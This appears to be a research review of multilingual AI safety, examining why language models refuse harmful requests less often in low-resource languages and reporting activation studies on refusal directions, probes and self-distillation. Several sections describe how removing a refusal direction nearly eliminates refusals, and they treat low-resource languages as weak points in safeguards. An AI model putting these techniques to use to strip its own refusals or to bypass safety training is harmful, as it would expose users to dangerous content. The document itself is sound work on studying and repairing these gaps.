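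The training method also matters, even when the languages stay the same. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of one model and no written refusals. The teacher copy receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student copy receives only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's, with more weight on tokens where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs.

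Qin and colleagues trained models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali requests and tested them with MultiJail, counting both harmful and irrelevant responses as failures. In Swahili, which was not one of the training languages, Llama 3 8B's failure rate fell from 69.5% to 6.0% when the teacher wrote the training responses. Supervised training on safe responses written by GPT-4o in the same four languages lowered it only to 50.8%. A researcher who tried only supervised training could have concluded that Llama 3 knew too little Swahili to become safe in it.

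Qwen3 8B's failure rate fell much less in Swahili, from 94.9% to 63.8%. Irrelevant responses made up 57.1 points of the remaining failures, and harmful answers only 6.7. Its following rate was about 43%, and about 16% of its relevant responses were harmful. Qin and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasoned safely in English but failed to write a valid response in Swahili. More examples of refusals might lower the harmful rate, but Qwen3 would have to learn to write better Swahili to raise its following rate.

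## Measurements of harm recognition inside the network

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and failed to refuse. Researchers try to tell which happened by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the request. In many low-resource languages, the activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model rarely refuses. But the distinction is much weaker when the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and in some languages it almost disappears.

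### How a harmfulness direction is computed

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually take the list for the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request. They average these lists over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtract:

difference = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests

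direction = difference ÷ length of the difference

score = activation · direction

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The score measures how far a request lies along the line from harmless to harmful.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful English requests are at (5, 3) and (7, 5), with a mean of (6, 4), and two harmless ones are at (1, 0) and (3, 2), with a mean of (2, 1). The difference between the means is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The request at (5, 3) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8. The same direction can score the Swahili translations of these requests.

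| Request | English activation | English score | Swahili activation | Swahili score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 3) | 5.8 | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Harmful 2 | (7, 5) | 8.6 | (4, 2) | 4.4 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Harmless 2 | (3, 2) | 3.6 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

If the model refuses any request that scores above 4.7, halfway between the two English averages, it refuses both harmful requests in English and neither in Swahili. Within each language, though, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

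The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is 1 in both languages here because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. A model can therefore have an AUC of 1 in a language and still refuse nothing in it, if every score falls below the threshold.

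Some researchers instead train a probe, a small classifier that labels requests as harmful or harmless from the model's activations. Both methods find patterns that correlate with harm, but the model may not use those patterns. To test whether a direction affects refusal, researchers remove or increase the part of the activations that lies along it and check whether the model refuses less or more.

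### One direction for many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with requests translated from English into 13 languages. Removing the direction computed from English made models refuse far fewer harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had about the same effect, and models then typically refused at most 10% of harmful requests. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. The mechanism that makes a model refuse harmful requests therefore seems to be largely shared between languages in which the model usually refuses them, which the paper calls safety-aligned.

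Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English and 3.5% in German. These figures count every response that is not a refusal, so they may include irrelevant text. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's failure rate to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues attribute failures to refuse harmful requests outside English to weak separation between harmful and harmless requests inside the network. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and 0 means they overlap.

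| Model | English | German | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English had the highest score in all three models, but Llama and Qwen separated the two groups better in Yoruba than in German. Both models still refused far less often in Yoruba, which suggests that weak separation is not the main cause of low refusal rates.

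Wang and colleagues call this a refusal direction, while others call a direction calculated the same way a harmfulness direction. Models refuse most harmful requests in English, so the difference between the two averages reflects both the harmfulness of a request and the model's upcoming refusal. Wang and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

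### Harm that scores too low to trigger refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto, extended the same requests to 23 languages. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of web-crawl data, a rough proxy for pretraining share. The low-resource group was Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests. The figures are percentages of requests refused.

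| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The exact rates depend on the grader. In German, Llama failed to refuse 18.7% of harmful requests here but 3.5% in the earlier study, which used a different grader on what appear to be the same requests.

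Aziz and colleagues computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. When they used it to score requests in the other languages, the AUC was mostly above 0.85 and well above chance even in the weakest case. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate, like Swahili in the two-dimensional example.

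Harmful requests in the low-resource languages also had lower scores on average in all three models. Adding the direction to the activations increased refusals, but the low-resource languages needed a larger addition than the high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rate. The models therefore seem to detect harm in many of the low-resource requests, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

As expected, lowering the threshold for each language helped. The researchers trained a classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. During the response, they added the direction if the classifier labelled the request harmful and removed it otherwise. Average refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. Qwen and Gemma improved even without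 examples from the low-resource languages, but Llama got worse, so its scores had to be adjusted for each language.

The requests that the models still did not refuse suggest that the problem differs between models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 93.7% of them. In Qwen, it had labelled 67.8% of them harmful, but adding the direction had not produced a refusal. Qwen's results were most extreme in Amharic, where 52.1% of all harmful requests were labelled harmful and still not refused. A low score cannot fully explain these cases. Qwen may write Amharic too poorly to produce a recognisable refusal, or refusal in Amharic may depend on something besides this direction.

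A downward shift should also reduce refusals of harmless requests, but these refusals rose from about 1% in the high-resource languages to 9.8% in the low-resource ones. Without Yoruba, the low-resource figure is 6.5%, and grading errors may account for much of the remaining rise. People checked 600 low-resource responses and found that the grader had mislabelled about 7% of the non-refusals as refusals.

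### How thin pretraining could lower the scores

A low score may come from too little pretraining text. A model that has seen a Swahili word for a weapon only a few times may link it only loosely to the concept it learned from English. Its activations for a request containing that word would then move only part of the way towards the harmful side. Pretraining may therefore be to blame, although the title of the study by Aziz and colleagues could suggest otherwise by contrasting failures of action with failures of representation.

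Incomplete comprehension can also produce both a lower average and a high AUC. Suppose harmless requests score around 2, and harmful requests score around 7 when the model understands them. If the model does not understand 30% of the harmful requests at all, and these also score around 2, the average harmful score falls to 5.5. The AUC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, because the understood requests always outscore the harmless ones and the others do so half the time. A model can therefore have an AUC of 0.85 while missing the harm in 30% of harmful requests.

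If such a model refused every harmful request it understood, it would refuse 70% of all harmful requests. That is close to Gemma's average refusal rate in the low-resource languages but more than twice Qwen's. So where the AUC is 0.85 or higher, a complete failure to understand some requests cannot explain most of the missing refusals in Qwen and Llama, although a weaker signal in every request still could.

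A lack of Swahili safety examples could also explain the shift. Safety training in English would teach a model to refuse at the scores that English requests produce, but not at the lower scores that Swahili requests produce. Adding Swahili safety examples could lower the threshold for refusal or raise the scores. More Swahili pretraining text could also raise the scores, perhaps enough to reach the English threshold. Scarce text and scarce safety examples could therefore both cause the shift, and measuring it in a finished model cannot show how much each contributes.

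### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A high AUC is also easier to reach when harmless requests have little in common with harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Suppose a model has learned the Swahili word for "kill" but little else in a request. It could separate requests about murder from requests for recipes, but not from harmless questions like "How do I kill a Python process?"

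Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and similar-looking safe ones. They trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages. For comparison, they repeated the test with harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Length alone distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.69 in that comparison and 0.53 in XSTest. The AUCs below are for Qwen2.5 7B.

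| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Similar-looking harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.55 in Amharic. The paper treats 200 XSTest requests as harmful but describes them as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. This is probably a slip, because XSTest consists of 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones.

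Translation quality does not fully explain the drop. The Telugu and Vietnamese requests survived translation back into English about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. Another possible cause is how the model splits words into tokens. Qwen used about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original. Token counts do not fully explain the drop either, because Hindi needed slightly more tokens than Amharic but its AUC fell far less. After Balani and Panda controlled for both translation quality and token counts, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. With only nine languages, they could not separate the two.

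Their probes also had an advantage in languages that the model knows well. They trained the probes on all the English requests and then tested them on translations of the same requests. If a model represents a French request almost exactly like its English original, a probe can label it correctly because it has learned the original's label. The low result in Amharic may therefore show that Qwen matches Amharic sentences poorly to their English originals, whether or not they are harmful. That would be evidence of weak competence, but not specifically of a failure to recognise harm. Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on requests that they had not used to compute the direction.

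Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, also used closely matched requests. They replaced the harmful phrase in each of 385 requests with a harmless one and kept the sentence structure, so that a letter inciting violence became a letter encouraging peace. They then translated both versions into 17 languages and trained separate probes for each language. In three models, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in high- and medium-resource languages and in a third group that included Hindi and Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the later layers.

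The Swahili result supports the idea that models can detect harm without refusing, since Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful Swahili requests. But a probe trained in Swahili can use any pattern that distinguishes the two versions, including one that does not affect refusals. An English direction is a stricter test because it works only if the model represents harm in Swahili the same way it does in English.

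### Languages with little trace of the English direction

The form of the signal does seem to differ in some languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language and measured how much of the English difference it contained:

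retained share = (difference in language L · English difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference)

In the earlier example, the English difference is (4, 3) and the Swahili difference is (3, 1), so the retained share is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. In the real models, the retained share was 27% for Swahili in Llama. It was below 10% in every other case, and sometimes negative.

The AUC can be high even when the retained share is small, because it depends on how the gap between harmful and harmless requests compares with the variation within each group. A negative share is harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, because it means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. In Amharic, the share was −1.2% in Qwen and −7.4% in Llama, although Aziz and colleagues had found an AUC well above chance for both models. The studies used different requests, and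 Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone instead of one from ten languages. Oppong and colleagues also warn that the models split Amharic into so many tokens that the measurements may have been distorted.

Oppong and colleagues also rewrote the requests with local references. The differences computed from the literal and localised versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical directions). The researchers conclude that the models encode the concepts but do not connect them to refusal. This conclusion is doubtful because both calculations subtract the same average for harmless requests, which raises the similarity. Native speakers also judged the models' understanding to be weak or mixed in most of these languages, and the responses were often repetitive or switched language.

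Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, asked whether a useful refusal direction can come from a language in which the model seldom refuses. Ivanova used Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to Wang and colleagues' set of requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after each direction was removed.

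| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The Bashkir and Tajik rates were already so high that they had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the largest possible increase:

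normalised change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (100 − rate before)

This gives 0.81 in Bashkir and 0.89 in Tajik for the English direction. The Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik requests, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir requests instead of fewer.

Removing the Tajik direction raised the rate in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a normalised change of 0.63. Ivanova's conclusion that the Tajik and Bashkir directions do not reliably change refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction had a weaker effect in Belarusian, with a normalised change of 0.25. Both directions therefore seem to contain some of the shared signal, mixed with a lot of noise.

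These results are compatible with a shared direction that a model activates only weakly in some languages. The English direction still affected the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and Tajik, but adding it left 41% of harmful requests unrefused in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, compared with 1% in Belarusian. Harmful and harmless requests were also less clearly separated in Bashkir and Tajik, with silhouette scores of 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.36 in English.

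Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian, which has far more text. Tajik is close to Persian but uses a different script. Poor translation could also weaken the signal, particularly in Bashkir, where the translation checks relied on knowledge of Russian and Turkish.

*Minionese* reports the same gradual weakening. The angle between the English harm signal and another language's was 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource group. At 60 degrees, half of a signal's length lies along the English one, and at 85 degrees 9% does. Ifebi and colleagues infer that the harm signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal in languages such as Swahili, and that it breaks down in the lowest-resource group. Noise may account for part of the larger angle, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always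 close to 90 degrees apart.

### Why a readable signal may not be understanding

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found almost no readable harm signal in prompts that mixed English with another language. Probes trained on English had AUCs of 0.36 to 0.61 across four models and ten languages. Retraining them on ten languages lowered the average AUC by only 0.006.

The probes did no better on the English items, where the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.58, than on the mixed-language items. Their failure therefore cannot come from a weak command of the other languages, and it is not good evidence that mixing languages hides the harm. The labels came from Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, and either those labels or the format of the prompts may have caused the failure.

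The same study also found that predicting a model's response is different from detecting a harmful request. In one example, a probe for harmful requests gave a request a score of 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses gave it 0.069, and the model refused. In an experiment that did not vary language, the probe for unsafe responses was also tested on harmful requests alone. It separated those that led to unsafe responses from the rest, with an AUC of 0.973 in Llama. A similar probe in Swahili could show what distinguishes the harmful requests that a model refuses from those it answers.

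A readable harm signal shows only that the activations contain information correlated with harm, which could be a single alarming word, a borrowed English term or the usual phrasing of harmful requests. The model detects something, but it may still misunderstand what the user wants. Asking the model what a request is for tests its understanding more directly, although a model that understands the request may still fail because it writes the language badly.

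Causal tests provide more evidence, but it is also limited. If adding the direction makes a model refuse Swahili requests, the model can refuse in Swahili when the signal is strong enough. This does not establish that the original, weaker signal came from understanding the request, because a strong enough addition can make a model refuse harmless requests too.

### What the measurements leave open about language share

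None of these studies varied the amount of pretraining text in each language, so they have the same confound as ordinary refusal tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may transfer across languages only because the languages they tested were well represented in pretraining.

The measurements would be more informative if researchers controlled how the models were trained. They could score harmful and harmless Hausa requests in a safety-trained model before and after further pretraining on Hausa text, again with a copy trained on extra English as the control. Researchers could run part of this experiment without new training by using the copies of OLMo 2 that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained.

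If the scores of harmful Hausa requests moved towards the English scores and those of similar harmless requests did not, the added Hausa text would have strengthened the harm signal. If refusals also rose, the scarcity of Hausa text would explain at least part of the refusal gap. If the scores rose but refusals did not, the researchers could add Hausa safety examples and test whether the model began to refuse requests with the same scores. They would need to recompute the English direction after each stage, because further training can change it.
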